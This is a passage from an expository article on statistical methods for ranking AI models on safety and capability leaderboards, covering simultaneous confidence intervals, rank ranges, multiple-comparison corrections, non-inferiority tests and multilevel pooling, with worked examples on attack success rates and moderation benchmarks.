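The method can also put an upper limit on how far a buyer's chosen model falls short of the safest one. Hsu (1981), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for all Distances from the "Best"*, derived simultaneous upper limits on how far each option falls short of the best. Hsu (1984), in *Constrained Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multiple Comparisons with the Best*, added lower limits at the same confidence level. The 1984 version compares each model with the best of the *other* models. For ASR, let g be the lowest ASR among the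 other models minus the model's own. If g is positive, the model is the safest, and g is its lead. The interval for g is the observed value plus or minus the threshold times the standard error. If that interval lies entirely above or below zero, the method extends it to zero.

In the sandbox test, the one-sided threshold for four models is 2.06, and the gaps among the three low-scoring models have standard errors of about 0.65 points. The interval for g runs from −1.1 to 1.5 points for Mythos 5.2, from −1.5 to 1.1 for Opus 5.5 and from −3.3 to 0 for Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 is therefore not the safest, and neither is Mythos 5, but Mythos 5.2 or Opus 5.5 could be. A buyer who chooses Mythos 5.2 gets a model at most 1.1 points worse than the safest. The interval for Sonnet 5.5 ends at exactly zero, so this method shows that Sonnet 5.5 is worse than the safest model but gives no minimum gap. The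 pairwise table did give a minimum because it used the stricter threshold.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, an ICML 2026 paper, applies a paired-bootstrap version of this method to language models, using data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which publicly ranks models by accuracy on capability tests. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the listed winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time. The corrected sets contained the best model at least 95% of the time across synthetic data and six calibrated leaderboard tasks, but they held between 8 and 35 models. The winner was similarly unstable in a simulated leaderboard based on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

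These results are strong evidence against reading "ranked first" as "the best", but weaker evidence that following the ranking does harm. When many models are almost equal, the top-ranked model may be only a fraction of a point behind the true best, and the intervals for g would show that. A set of 35 models also does little to help someone who has to choose one, so the size of the possible loss is often more useful than the list.

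### From pairwise gaps to rank ranges

A *rank range* is the lowest and highest rank a model could truly hold, given the data. Al Mohamad and colleagues obtain rank ranges from Tukey's intervals by counting. With rank 1 for the lowest ASR among M models, a model's range runs

from 1 + (number of models shown to be safer) to M − (number of models shown to be less safe).

If none of the pairwise conclusions is wrong, none of the ranges can be wrong, so the ranges hold jointly with at least 95% probability and need no further correction. A model could hold any rank in its range. In the sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both have the range 1–2, so either could be the safest, while Sonnet 5.5 is third and Mythos 5 fourth.

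Converting pairwise results to rank ranges loses some information. In the worked example from the section on Holm's procedure, Bonferroni showed only that A is safer than C and D. That gives A the range 1–2, B the range 1–4, and C and D the range 2–4. The ranges of A and C overlap at rank 2, even though the pairwise test showed that A is safer than C. A reader who treats overlapping rank ranges as a tie will miss differences that the data support, so a leaderboard should also publish its pairwise results.

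Al Mohamad and colleagues show that the ranges have exactly the stated coverage when all the true values are equal and are wider than necessary otherwise. They offer a less strict threshold for cases where exact ties are impossible. Their formulas assume independent scores, like those of the 64 Dutch hospitals they rank. Models that answer the same items need the paired max-t intervals instead, but the counting is the same.

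Bootstrapping the ranking itself and reporting the middle 95% of each model's ranks fails when models are tied. If one of two equally safe models happened to do better on the real items, it also does better in most of the bootstrap samples, so its lead looks more secure than it is. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrapped rank ranges covered the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them. Coverage stayed at 98% or above for ranges built by counting Holm's rejections. The max-t bootstrap avoids this problem because it resamples the errors in the estimated gaps between models, not the ranks.

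### Rank ranges on real leaderboards

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) makes the bootstrap of ranks work by drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. Chance then has more influence on each resampled ranking, so small accidental leads are less likely to survive. The paper examines 14 benchmarks, none of them for safety. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 programming tasks, two entries tied for first at 79.2%. Both had a rank range of 1–6, and the top tier held 13 entries. Several models shared the top tier in 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

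These figures use 80% rank ranges that hold for one model at a time. At 95%, the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified grows to 24 entries. But being in that tier does not mean a model could be the best, because the rule only requires that the ranges of all its members share at least one rank. Of the seven highest entries, all in the tier, only three had a range that included rank 1.

Xu and colleagues also estimate that luck inflates the winning score by 0.9 points for the SWE-bench leaders. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. On a safety leaderboard, the same effect would make the lowest ASR look too low.

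Khosravi and Huo reached a more favorable result with 395 models from the older Open LLM Leaderboard. Their method, which also allows repeated looks at the data, established 86% of the true pairwise orderings on MMLU after half the questions and 99.6% by the end. Most of those pairs had scores that were far apart. Among the twenty highest-scoring models, the method established half of the orderings on MMLU at the halfway point, 2% on WinoGrande, a smaller test of common sense, and none on ARC-Challenge, a smaller science test. By the end, it had established at least 82% of the orderings among these twenty models on each of the six benchmarks.

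The two papers seem to disagree mainly because they estimate different things. Khosravi and Huo define the true order in this experiment as the order on the complete benchmark, and by the end the evaluator has seen every question in it. Xu and colleagues treat the tasks as a sample from a larger population. A claim that one model will be safer than another on future prompts also extends beyond the tasks tested, so the 99.6% figure offers it little support.

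*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, by Neuhof and Benjamini, shows how much this choice affects the results. It analyses one set of MMLU results from 15 models, covering 57 subjects with 100 questions each and 100 wordings of the prompt. With all 570,000 combinations treated as separate observations, the rank ranges separated the models clearly. With the 57 subjects as the observations, the ranges overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. Only the second analysis allows conclusions about new subjects. When the researchers also required a gap to exceed 2 points to count, ranges overlapped in both analyses.

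Safety reports usually cover several suites, and a model may rank well on one and badly on another. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* combines a model's separate rank ranges into one that predicts its rank on a new task of the same kind. For each model, the method sorts the lower and upper ends separately across all tasks, then discards the smallest lower ends and the largest upper ends. With 47 MMLU subjects and 50% error allowed at this stage, the combined range runs from the 12th-smallest lower end to the 36th-smallest upper end. The individual ranges each had a 5% chance of error, and the allowed errors of the two stages add up, so the combined range was guaranteed only at least 45% coverage. Every model's range met that guarantee on ten subjects that the researchers had held back.

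A wide combined range can have two causes. On TabArena, a leaderboard for predictions from tables of data, two of the top methods had identical combined ranges. One had an uncertain rank on most datasets, while the other's rank was precise on some datasets and uncertain on others. Someone choosing between them would also need to see their ranges on each dataset.

This method is too weak for a safety report with five suites. Its formula requires the error allowed in the second stage to be at least 2/(N + 1) for N tasks, or one third for five suites. With a 5% error per suite, even a range from the best to the worst rank in any of the five would be guaranteed to cover the rank on a new suite only 62% of the time. A 90% guarantee with the same error per suite would require at least 39 suites. The suites would also have to be random draws from some population of suites, which is hard to argue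 for suites that a developer selected.

### Checking whether intervals overlap

As a shortcut, many leaderboards give each model's score an ordinary 95% interval and treat two models as different if their intervals do not overlap. Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, computes its *rank spread* this way. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals have an upper end above its lower end. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) grades safety suites with the same rule, using a *separability* score equal to the share of model pairs whose 95% intervals for ASR do not overlap.

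For two independent scores with the same standard error s, each 95% interval extends 1.96s on either side of the score, so the intervals don't overlap when the gap between the scores exceeds 3.92s. The standard error of the gap is √2 × s, so the gap must exceed 3.92/√2 = 2.77 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. For a single pair, requiring that the intervals don't overlap is therefore much stricter than the usual 5% test.

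Checking whether 95% intervals overlap is too lenient for a whole leaderboard. Twenty equally safe models form 190 pairs, each with a 0.0056 probability of being falsely separated, so we should expect about one false separation. The chance of at least one is about 38%. Tukey's method would hold that chance to 5% by requiring a difference of 3.54 standard errors. The overlap check is even more lenient when the models' standard errors differ. If one model's standard error is three times the other's, their intervals stop overlapping at a difference of only 2.48 standard errors of the difference.

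When models are scored on shared items, the overlap rule can instead be too strict. Suppose the scores of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the gap then falls to s, but the intervals still separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92s, or 3.92 standard errors. That threshold is stricter than Tukey's for 20 models. The two thresholds agree at a correlation of about 0.4. The overlap rule has no fixed error rate because it ignores the correlation, which a paired comparison takes into account.

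In practice the difference can be small. Neuhof and Benjamini recomputed Arena's rank spreads for 45 models, applying Holm's correction to one model at a time. About half of the ranges stayed the same, and most of the others widened slightly. Claude Sonnet 4's, for example, went from 27–32 to 25–35. A bigger problem is that Arena counts two models as tied when their rank spreads overlap. Under that rule, A and C in the worked example would count as tied, although A is demonstrably safer.

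Separability is less vulnerable to false positives because it is a share of pairs rather than a claim about any one pair. If all the models were equally safe, the expected score would be about 0.6%. But *Jailbreak Distillation* tests all models on the same prompts, so if their results are positively correlated, the score understates the share of pairs the suite can distinguish. An evaluator with item-level results could instead report the share of pairs whose simultaneous paired interval excludes zero.

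## The view that the wording of the claim decides the correction

Simultaneous intervals protect every comparison a reader might pick out of a table, but a safety report often rests on one claim, such as "A is safer than B on every suite". Some statisticians would work out what would make that claim false, and correct only for the number of ways chance could lead someone to assert it wrongly. The same ten test results may then need no correction for one claim and a full correction for another.

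Drug regulators reason this way about clinical trials, which usually measure several outcomes, called endpoints. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the correction depends on what the drug's sponsor has to show. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. Requiring both gives the sponsor no extra chance to succeed by luck, so each endpoint gets an uncorrected test. For a burn treatment, either faster wound closure or less scarring may be enough. The sponsor then has two chances to succeed by luck and must correct for them.

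The same reasoning applies to suites as to endpoints. Because the claims are directional, each suite's null hypothesis is that A is no safer than B. The FDA usually allows an error rate of α = 0.025 for such one-sided tests, which is the half of a two-sided test's 5% error rate on the side favoring the drug. The calculations below use the same level.

### "Safer on every suite"

Under Berger's *intersection-union test* (1982), an evaluator can claim that A is safer on every suite, with no correction, when each suite's own test is significant at level α. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) gives the short proof. If the claim is false, A is no safer on at least one suite. The evaluator can then make the claim only if that suite's test gives a false positive, which has a probability of at most α. This bound holds for any number of suites and any correlation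 between them.

Requiring a significant result on every suite lowers *power*, the probability of detecting a difference that exists. The FDA gives the example of two independent endpoints with 80% power each, which both succeed only 64% of the time. Ten independent suites would all succeed only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), even if A is safer on every one. Raising that to 80% would take about 98% power on each suite, which requires roughly twice as many items. The chance of succeeding on all ten is higher if the suites' results tend to agree.

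Requiring a model to pass all ten tests does not justify relaxing each one, even though ten simultaneous false positives are very improbable. The FDA rejects proposals to raise the level for each endpoint from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07 on these grounds. If a model is far safer on nine suites but only equal on the tenth, it passes nine tests almost every time, so the chance of falsely claiming that it is safer on all ten is about the level set for the tenth test.

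### "Safer on at least one suite"

When a false positive on any one suite can produce a false claim, the full correction applies. With ten suites and Bonferroni, the smallest p-value must be at most α/10.

Even with the full correction, this claim is much easier to establish than "safer on every suite". Suppose again that A is truly safer on all ten suites, each with 80% power before correction. Bonferroni cuts the power on each suite to about 50%, but at least one of the ten still shows a significant difference 99.9% of the time. The size of the correction is a poor guide to how much a claim asserts, since a model could be less safe than its rival on nine suites and still satisfy this claim.

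### "Safer on at least r of K suites"

The *partial conjunction test*, which Benjamini and Heller developed in 2008, lies between these extremes. Dror, Baumer and colleagues recommend it in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) for comparing two programs on many datasets. The null hypothesis is that A is truly safer on fewer than r of the K suites. The evaluator rejects this hypothesis if the r-th smallest p-value is at most α/(K − r + 1).

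If the null hypothesis is true, A is no safer on at least K − r + 1 suites. Any set of exactly K − r + 1 such suites leaves r − 1 others. If r p-values fall below the threshold, at least one must therefore come from the set and be a false positive. By the union bound, the chance of a false positive in the set is at most (K − r + 1) × α/(K − r + 1) = α.

With r = 1 this is Bonferroni, and with r = K it is the intersection-union test. The last column of the table again assumes ten independent suites on which A is truly safer, each with 80% power before correction.

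| Claim | p-value that must pass | Threshold | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer on at least 1 of 10 | smallest | α/10 | 99.9% |
| Safer on at least 5 of 10 | 5th smallest | α/6 | 77% |
| Safer on at least 8 of 10 | 8th smallest | α/3 | 28% |
| Safer on all 10 | largest | α | 11% |

An evaluator with no particular r in mind can test r = 1, then r = 2, and so on until a test fails. The thresholds are α/K, α/(K − 1) and so on, the same as in Holm's procedure, so the largest r that passes is the number of Holm rejections. That number is a valid lower bound on the number of suites on which A is safer. With probability at least 1 − α, Holm's procedure rejects no true null hypothesis, and in that case A is safer on every suite it counts.

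Dror and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, some of them correlated, with no true differences. Counting the datasets with p-values below 0.05 overstated the number of true differences in 94% of runs, compared with 4.6% for the Bonferroni-based count. A more powerful count based on Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values together, overstated it in 23% because the method assumes the datasets are independent.

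The p-values also have to be one-sided. In one of the paper's real examples, two programs label the words of 23 languages with parts of speech, and the corrected count is six. But the accuracies in the same table show that each program did better in three of those six languages. The data therefore support "different in at least six languages" but not "better in at least six".

A recent safety benchmark shows how the method affects a published claim. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their own moderation model, BabelGuard-7B, with PolyGuard-Qwen, the best of 11 rivals on average. Moderation models classify requests and responses as safe or unsafe. The comparison used eight test sets from six existing benchmarks and scored each model by F1, which combines the share of unsafe content that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

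| Test set | BabelGuard-7B minus PolyGuard-Qwen (F1) | Unadjusted 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PGP, responses | 0.13 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| MultiJail | 0.07 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Nemotron, responses | 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Nemotron, queries | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| PGP, queries | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| XSafety | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.03 |
| CSRT | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.04 |
| RTP-LX, queries | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.01 |

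Zhao and colleagues count the top four as significant improvements. They give no p-values, but the widths of the intervals allow rough estimates. The first three sets pass Holm's thresholds easily. Nemotron queries would need a p-value of at most 0.025/5 = 0.005, and the estimate is about 0.002 or 0.007, depending on whether it is calculated from the reported difference or from the middle of the interval. The last four are not significant even without a correction. So the data support "better on at least three of the eight", and possibly four. The estimates are rough partly because the intervals look odd. For PGP responses, the reported difference is at the very top of its interval.

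The count also gives all eight sets equal weight, although BabelGuard's training data included 25,000 examples from the Nemotron benchmark's training set. When Zhao and colleagues trained it on BabelSafe data alone, it scored 0.87 on Nemotron queries and 0.80 on responses, compared with 0.86 and 0.85 for PolyGuard-Qwen. Most of BabelGuard's advantage on those two sets may therefore come from training on Nemotron examples.

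### "The safest model tested"

Hung and Fithian prove that, under certain conditions, one ordinary two-sided test between the winner and the runner-up is enough to justify calling the winner the best. When those conditions hold, an evaluator who calls one of ten models the safest doesn't need to correct for making nine comparisons or for picking the winner after the fact. Their example is a 2016 poll of 890 Iowa Republicans, in which Donald Trump had about 276 supporters, Ted Cruz had 214, and the other candidates had fewer. Testing whether Trump and Cruz were tied among their 490 combined supporters gives a p-value of 0.006, which justifies the claim that Trump led the whole field.

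The proof tests the null hypothesis that the winner is not the best, meaning that at least one rival is as good or better. The intersection-union test therefore applies, so every rival's p-value must fall below the significance level, with no correction for multiple comparisons. Under the paper's conditions, the runner-up's p-value is always the largest. To allow for picking the winner, Hung and Fithian calculate each p-value only among outcomes in which that candidate wins. This excludes the half of the distribution in which the runner-up would have been ahead, which doubles the one-sided p-value. The doubling is the same for any number of candidates, and a two-sided test already includes it.

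In the worked example with models A to D, the comparison of A with B had a p-value of 0.020, and Holm's procedure could not separate them. If the conditions hold, the same p-value is enough to justify "A is the safest of the four". The evaluator may then test B against C in the same way and continue down the list until a test fails. Here the test of B against C fails, with a p-value of 0.300, so the evaluator can conclude nothing about the order of the other three. With ten models, the winner needs a lead of 1.96 standard errors, compared with 2.42 to reduce the earlier set of possible safest models to one. If the lead is too small, this test supports no conclusion, but the set still shows which models could be the safest.

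Hung and Fithian's procedure requires a statistical model in which the scores are interchangeable apart from their true rates, and a technical condition called Schur concavity. Scores meet both requirements when each AI model is tested on its own random sample of the same number of items, but may not when some scores are more precise than others. Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker (2025), in *Gaussian Rank Verification*, construct a case with five candidates in which the best one is truly better by only a small margin and has a very noisy score. When that score comes out low, two precisely measured rivals take the top places, and the test between them can be highly significant. At a nominal 5% level, the procedure then verifies a false winner at least 34.4% of the time overall. A leaderboard could have this problem if it tested one model on far fewer items than the rest.

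Paired scores on shared items generally don't meet the conditions either. For correlated normal scores, Hung and Fithian's result requires every pair of models to have the same correlation, but two versions of one model will probably fail on more of the same items than two unrelated models. *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure* (Sood, 2025) removes this restriction. The evaluator divides the winner's lead over each rival by the standard error of that lead, then applies the ordinary two-sided test to the smallest result. For paired scores, the largest of the winner's paired p-values must therefore be at most 0.05. In the worked example, the largest is still the 0.020 for A and B, so the claim about A is still justified.

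Sood assumes normally distributed scores with known variances and correlations. Evaluators have to estimate the variances and correlations from the data, which is reasonable with many items but not when several models have refused almost every item.

A smaller change of wording, from "safer" to "at least as safe", also matters because it lowers the required lead from 1.96 standard errors to 1.64. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) proves that, for two normally distributed scores with equal variance, a one-sided 5% test is enough to say that the winner is *at least as good as* the loser. If the two are equally good, that claim is true whichever one wins, so it can be wrong only when the worse one wins. The claim that the winner is *better* needs the larger lead because it is false in a tie, and either one could win by luck.

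### "No worse anywhere and better somewhere"

A developer replacing an old model often wants to claim that the new one is no worse, but the absence of a significant difference does not establish this. The claim requires a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest increase in ASR that would still count as no worse. The null hypothesis is that the new model's ASR is higher by at least the margin. The evaluator rejects it if the confidence interval for the increase lies entirely below the margin.

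In the sandbox test, the marginal interval for Opus 5.5 minus Mythos 5.2 ran from −0.9 to 1.3 points. With a margin of 2 points, Opus 5.5 is no worse than Mythos 5.2, but this cannot be concluded with a margin of 1 point. For Sonnet 5.5 minus Mythos 5.2, the interval was 0.7 to 3.3 points. With a margin of 4 points, Sonnet 5.5 would count as "no worse" even though it used outside material significantly more often. The rate for Mythos 5.2 was only 3.1%, so a rate more than twice as high would fall within that margin.

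To claim that a new model is no worse than the old one on any suite, every non-inferiority test must pass, so each can be run at level α without correction. The claim that it is better on at least one suite needs a Bonferroni or Holm correction, because a single passing superiority test would be enough to support it. The FDA describes a procedure for combining two such groups of tests, *serial gatekeeping*, in which the second group begins only if every test in the first has passed, and then has the full α available. Requiring every non-inferiority test to pass lowers power. If the new model is exactly as safe as the old one on ten independent suites, with 80% power to show non-inferiority on each, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time.

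BabelGuard-7B would pass this test on all eight sets with a margin of 0.03 in F1. With a margin of 0.02, the rounded intervals are not precise enough to determine the result on two sets, and with 0.01 the model fails. Zhao and colleagues set no margin and report that the model has no significant disadvantage on any set, which is a weaker claim.

If some suites matter more than others, the evaluator can test them in a fixed order, each at the full level α, and stop at the first failure. This is valid because any false claim requires rejecting the first true null hypothesis in the order, which happens with probability at most α. However, a poor order can lose a strong result. In an example from the FDA, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has one of 0.001, so the second result does not count, although it would have passed a Bonferroni correction.

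Testing for non-inferiority and then superiority on a single suite follows a natural fixed order and needs no correction. If there is a second suite, then once the new model has proved no worse on the first, the developer may want to test both whether it is better there and whether it is no worse on the second. Both claims could be false, so the FDA would have the developer either divide α between them or test them in a fixed order.

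### "Safer on average"

A claim about the average over suites needs only one test, and it is usually the easiest to establish because random errors on different suites partly cancel out. But it shows only that the weighted sum of the gaps favors A. If A's ASR is 3 points lower on nine suites and 15 points higher on the tenth, its average is still 1.2 points lower, but few buyers would call A the safer model if the tenth suite covers biological weapons.

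Clinical trials have the same problem with *composite endpoints*, such as the first occurrence of a heart attack, stroke or death. The FDA warns that a drug can improve the composite mainly through its least important component, or while making a more important one worse. In RENAAL, a trial in patients with diabetic kidney disease, 52% of the first events were a doubling of a blood marker of poor kidney function, 19% were end-stage kidney disease and 29% were deaths. The FDA therefore wants sponsors to report every component. Sponsors don't need a correction if they use the components only to explain the overall result, but they do if they want to claim an effect on a particular component.

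BabelGuard-7B has an average F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for PolyGuard-Qwen. The four sets with significant gains account for more than 90% of that difference, and PGP responses alone account for over a third. "Better on average" accurately summarizes these scores, but a reader who needs to moderate prompts like those in CSRT or RTP-LX has no evidence of any gain.

### Choosing the sentence after seeing the results

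One objection to this view is that a developer can look at the results first and then pick whichever claim they support. If each of five candidate claims has a 2.5% chance of passing falsely, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 12.5%. Holm's count is valid for every claim of the form "at least r suites" at once, so a developer may decide on "at least three suites" after seeing the data without further correction. But it does not cover a choice among claims about the average, the overall winner and a favorite suite.

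The usual reply is that developers should register the claim beforehand. The FDA asks sponsors to specify all their main endpoints and analyses in advance, and not to change them after learning which patients received the drug. Other results may be reported descriptively if the drug's label does not present them as statistically rigorous conclusions. A similar rule would let an AI developer publish a full table of scores while making only one formal claim. Advocates of correcting every comparison can answer that readers will compare the rows anyway, and for a public leaderboard they are probably right. The FDA can also enforce its rule because it approves the label, whereas AI developers usually publish their own comparisons. Registration also does little to prevent selective claims if a developer has already run the test suites in private.

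*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) is a detailed example of such a plan. It is a protocol, with no results yet, for studying how language affects a model's accuracy and running costs, not its safety. Five overall hypotheses form one Holm family, and a single max-t threshold gives simultaneous intervals for all the individual effects behind them. A claim about a particular language, model or outcome requires both that the overall hypothesis is rejected under Holm and that the simultaneous interval excludes zero or the relevant margin. For accuracy, the planned non-inferiority margin is a loss of 2 percentage points.

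The simultaneous intervals alone would control the error rate for these specific claims, so requiring Holm as well makes the plan stricter than necessary. The plan also requires many model runs. Zhu and Wang started from 240 test items, but their simulations, which rest on provisional assumptions, reached 90% power for the planned claims only at 2,352 items in the main experiment. At 198 model runs per item, that would mean about 466,000 runs instead of 47,520.

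## The view that all models should be estimated together instead of corrected

In *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) argue that corrections like those in Zhu and Wang's plan guard against the wrong error. They would fit one statistical model to all the scores and then compare the AI models without further correction.

### The case against adjustment

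An older argument rejects adjustment without offering a replacement. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman wrote in 1990 that corrections assume chance explains every pattern until someone proves otherwise. He thought this a poor starting point for studying nature, where many associations are real. Adjustment then makes researchers miss true findings, and it makes the evidence for one finding depend on how many others they examined. Rothman preferred to report each result unadjusted and let later studies correct the mistakes.

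That works if later studies arrive before anyone acts on the results, but buyers often choose a model within weeks of its release. And when a leaderboard's top entries are nearly equal, chance does explain many of the gaps between them.

Gelman and colleagues share Rothman's doubts about the null hypothesis, but they take the multiplicity problem seriously. Like Tukey, they rarely believe that two true values are exactly equal. They worry less about false claims of a difference than about getting its sign wrong (a *Type S* error) or its magnitude wrong (a *Type M* error). Small test suites are prone to both errors. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, an observed gap must exceed 5.5 points to be significant. When the true gap is 1 point, every significant result in the right direction overstates it more than fivefold.

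Bonferroni and similar corrections only widen the interval around the estimated gap between two models, whereas Gelman and colleagues would change the estimate itself. They quote Greenland and Robins, who in 1991 called multiple comparisons an "opportunity to improve our estimates".

### How pooling shrinks a gap

A *multilevel model* describes the true rates as well as the scores. Suppose AI model j has true ASR θ_j and observed ASR y_j, and every score has the same standard error σ. The simplest two-level version is

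y_j ~ N(θ_j, σ²) and θ_j ~ N(μ, τ²).

The first level describes sampling error. The second treats the true rates as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, where τ is the true spread between the models.

This gives two sources of information about θ_j: the score, with variance σ², and the average of all the models, with variance τ². Bayes' theorem weights each by the inverse of its variance, so the combined estimate is

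(y_j/σ² + μ/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²) = μ + B(y_j − μ), where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Its variance is 1/(1/σ² + 1/τ²) = Bσ². Statisticians call this pull toward the average *shrinkage* or *partial pooling*.

In a comparison of models j and k, μ cancels out. The estimated gap is B(y_j − y_k), and its standard deviation is √B × √2σ. An uncorrected test would use z = (y_j − y_k)/(√2σ), while the pooled version is

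B(y_j − y_k) / (√B × √2σ) = √B × z.

Pooling shrinks the gap between two models by the factor B but shrinks its uncertainty only by √B, so fewer gaps look decisive. The pooled z exceeds 1.96 only if the original z exceeds 1.96/√B. When τ = σ, B is one half, so the original z must exceed 2.77.

| True spread between models | B | z needed | Chance that a gap with z = 1.96 points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
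| τ = 3σ | 0.90 | 2.07 | 3% |
| τ = 2σ | 0.80 | 2.19 | 4% |
| τ = σ | 0.50 | 2.77 | 8% |
| τ = σ/2 | 0.20 | 4.38 | 19% |

For example, suppose ten AI models each face 225 items, their ASRs are around 10%, and σ and τ are both 2 points. Two of the models score 6% and 14%. The uncorrected interval for this 8-point gap runs from 2.5 to 13.5 points, and Tukey's simultaneous interval runs from −0.9 to 16.9. Pooling halves the estimated gap to 4 points and gives an interval from 0.1 to 7.9, narrower than the other two.

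These formulas do not include the number of models, so adding models does not raise the threshold, though it does help the evaluator estimate τ. Pooling is stricter than Tukey's threshold of 3.16 for ten models if τ is below about 0.8σ, and more lenient if τ is above that.

Pooled estimates need no correction for the number of comparisons because they offer a different guarantee. If the true rates follow the assumed distribution, any claim whose pooled z exceeds 1.96 has at most a 2.5% chance of pointing the wrong way. This holds even if the evaluator picked the claim because it looked striking, since the calculation already uses all the data. But the 2.5% applies to each claim separately, so an evaluator who makes 100 such claims could expect two or three to be wrong.

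### Tests on schools and states

Gelman and colleagues tried the method on simulated data modeled on a study of coaching for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, in eight schools. The standard errors ranged from 9 to 18 points. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew eight true effects from a normal distribution and compared all 28 pairs.

| True spread | Method | Pairs declared different | Share of those in the right direction |
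|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | separate, uncorrected | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | multilevel | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | separate, uncorrected | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | multilevel | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller spread, the uncorrected tests flagged at least one difference in 47% of runs, and the multilevel model did so in 5%. That is a large improvement, but the direction was wrong for 11% of the differences the multilevel model flagged, instead of 2.5%. Eight schools are probably too few to estimate τ well. The model flags differences in the runs where chance makes the schools look unusually different, and in those runs it shrinks the estimates too little. A safety report on eight AI models would have the same problem.

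Pooling can detect more differences than a correction when the true differences are large. Gelman and colleagues used pooling to compare US states' average mathematics scores in 2007 and found more differences than the official method, which corrects for multiple comparisons. Part of this gain may come from their looser criterion. They declared a difference when the probability that it lay in a particular direction reached 95%, whereas an ordinary two-sided test corresponds to 97.5%.

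### HiBayES and NIST's mixed models

The UK AI Security Institute has built this approach into a software package. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) fit multilevel models to evaluation data in which questions are grouped into benchmarks and benchmarks into broader domains. They state that no adjustment for multiple comparisons is necessary because a single statistical model estimates all the parameters at once.

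The protection against false positives comes from the second level, which pulls the AI models' scores together. Estimating everything at once is not enough, because an ordinary regression with a separate coefficient for each AI model also does that, and its comparisons produce as many false positives as separate tests do.

In one example, Luettgau and colleagues compare GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 coding problems, the 95% intervals for accuracy were 47% to 53% for GPT-4o and 34% to 40% for Claude. On BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, they were 80% to 83% for GPT-4o and 75% to 78% for Claude. Ordinary t-tests also showed both differences, with t-values of 6.02 and 5.18. Those differences would remain significant after almost any correction, so the example doesn't test whether HiBayES makes correction unnecessary.

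HiBayES also has a questionable rule for equality. Luettgau and colleagues call two AI models equivalent if the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. But a model with an ASR of 20% on only 20 items has an interval of roughly 8% to 42%. Under this rule, it would be "equivalent" to a model with an ASR of 12% on 2,000 items, only because the evaluator tested the first model on so few items. A non-inferiority margin avoids this mistake.

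A follow-up study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares HiBayES with three simpler methods. On a test of AI agents, HiBayES's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples clusters. Lower sensitivity is useful when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. However, shrinkage makes estimates stable even when it pulls them toward the wrong value.

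NIST uses related methods for a different purpose. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) fits *mixed models* to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. Mixed models combine ordinary coefficients with effects drawn from a distribution. The paper separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two AI models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

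An average can hide differences in how scores vary, as an example in the summary shows. AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent than on the fallacy task, but their performance varied more between questions. An evaluator who wants a more precise score on the table task should therefore add new questions before repeating the old ones.

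NIST describes the random effects in these statistical models as question difficulties. If only the questions have random effects, the scores of the 22 AI models don't shrink toward each other, and their 231 pairs still need correction. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) follows this logic, using random effects for the 200 papers that several AI models answered questions about, a fixed coefficient for each AI model, and Dunnett's test to compare them with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

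By contrast, *Generics in science communication* (2026) makes no correction for multiple comparisons and cites Gelman and colleagues as justification. Its model includes random effects for the participants and for the scientific conclusions they judged. These effects pull each participant's estimate toward the average, but they don't shrink the differences between the groups being compared unless the model also gives the groups a distribution of their own.

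### Pooling across tasks

An evaluator can also share information between tasks. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, analyze 81,150 Arena votes comparing 30 AI models in ten categories, such as mathematics and creative writing. They assume that the table of scores has a *low-rank* structure, meaning that three underlying abilities explain the scores and each category weights those abilities differently. Under this assumption, a vote about mathematics is also evidence about a model's analytical skill.

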